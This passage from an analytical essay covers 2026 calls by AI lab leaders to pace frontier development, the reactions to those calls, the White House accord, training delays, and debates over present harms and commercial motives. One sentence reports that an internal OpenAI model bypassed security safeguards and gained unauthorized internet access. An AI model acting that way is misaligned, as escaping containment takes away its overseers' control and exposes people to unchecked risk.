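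2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, also called for a national law that would require tests of advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones.

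Amodei's rivals agreed with his essay within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared, and by lunchtime Altman had agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis wrote that evening that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Berkowitz says Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, though Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter as an individual.

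David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, warned that a slowdown would let China catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the leading companies.

Other critics thought the plan too weak. Karpf argued that the industry shouldn't set its own pace, least of all under the leading company. The proposal is also a strange response to Hubinger's estimate. If engineers thought a bridge had a 10 percent chance of collapsing and killing everyone in the city, people would expect them to close it, not just add inspectors and slow the traffic.

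### A slowdown reported as a pause

Amodei's essay said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman likewise said pacing did not mean stopping innovation. But many people heard that the companies wanted to stop. BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), a Reuters story, said the heads of the leading labs had called "for a pause in the technology's development".

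Something similar had happened in June, when Semafor reported that Anthropic had called for a global slowdown. The co-founder it quoted wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which is different from calling for a slowdown.

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares experimenting on those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. He argues that today's models are much more informative, so an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's case for a late pause, except that Amodei wants researchers to have the extra time while development continues.

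A slowdown could also be less dramatic than it sounds. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, so halving the pace would only return it to the speed of a year or two ago, when many people already thought AI was moving too fast.

### What companies and governments did next

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

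On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement has "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Sacks presented the accord as a success, while Amodei called it only "a start".

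The accord makes Amodei's first step more widespread but has no obvious effect on speed. On the third step, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help contain an accident and gives the two governments some practice in talking about AI, but it doesn't limit what either builds.

Anthropic went further on November 30, putting off pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei calls this wait a small first step toward a speed limit. Twenty-six such waits would add up to one of the extra years he wants. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every 60 days, the wait would lengthen that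 interval to 74 days at most, and probably less, because researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

Amodei also outlined a law that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced AI. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

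On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The case for these limits doesn't depend on extinction either, because even a superintelligence that would never hurt anyone could leave people with no say in the future.

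But the limits would move, because developers could pass each capability threshold once they had shown that their safeguards were sufficient. The education technology writer Stephen Downes, in a commentary of the same title (2026), dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since requiring companies to prove safety at each threshold could stop them for years if the proof was hard to get. Whether it did would depend on who judged the proof, since a company judging its own would have a strong incentive to accept it.

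The companies have delayed some training and promised to let inspectors in, but neither step is a halt. Three months after Coxon resigned, Amodei was still only proposing a law to control the pace of AI development.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics have complained for years that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. They argue that a journalist writing about killer robots isn't writing about a company whose software wrongly rejected a job applicant.

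The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants remained more concerned about those immediate harms than about catastrophe.

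That is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where time is limited, or about research budgets. But after Coxon's post, members of Congress begged the speaker of the House to keep them in session so that they could do something about AI. The warning had created political attention that didn't exist a week earlier, and some of it might go to present harms.

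Some laws meant to prevent extinction would also reduce present harms. Outside evaluators with access to a company's records could find evidence of fraud and bias as well as of dangerous agents. But a cap on training, like the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, would leave existing models in use, and any harm they do would continue. Someone who cares mainly about present harms should therefore support some of the measures that people worried about extinction want, but has little reason to spend effort on the others.

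### Whether it serves the companies

Another complaint is that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Critics say the talk either advertises the product by making it sound powerful or frightens governments into passing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Ng made the second accusation in 2023, saying that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open models. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said much the same about Amodei's September essay, which he read as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

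The advertising theory is a poor explanation of Coxon. He told Axios that he left two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic (*Scoop*, 2026), so he no longer gains if the company's value rises. The theory doesn't explain the customers' reaction very well either. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the promises to slow down alarmed some startups that rely on the companies' models. Altman also put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

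Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks and can be sued if they don't, so the warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship, though some people will see it as a boast.

The accusation about rules is better supported. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic was ahead when he wrote that, and limiting everyone's pace would make it harder for others to catch up. Musk's support wasn't disinterested either, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers.

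Sacks's dare provides a rough test, and the companies have partly passed it. Both delayed training before any law required it, and Lotz reports that both acknowledge that delaying hurts them competitively. But the delays so far are short, and neither company has had to show that it would stop competing. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors the same month it slowed down.

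The critics have interests too. Investors in rival companies gain from weak rules, just as the leading companies may gain from strong ones. A motive is a reason to check someone's evidence, and many people with no shares in AI companies have reached similar conclusions about the danger.

Motives matter more when a company proposes a particular law. Heck asked the government to stop sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. She also asked it to assume the power to block unsafe models, including Anthropic's. The second request is much harder to explain as self-interest, provided Anthropic has no say in who tests the models.
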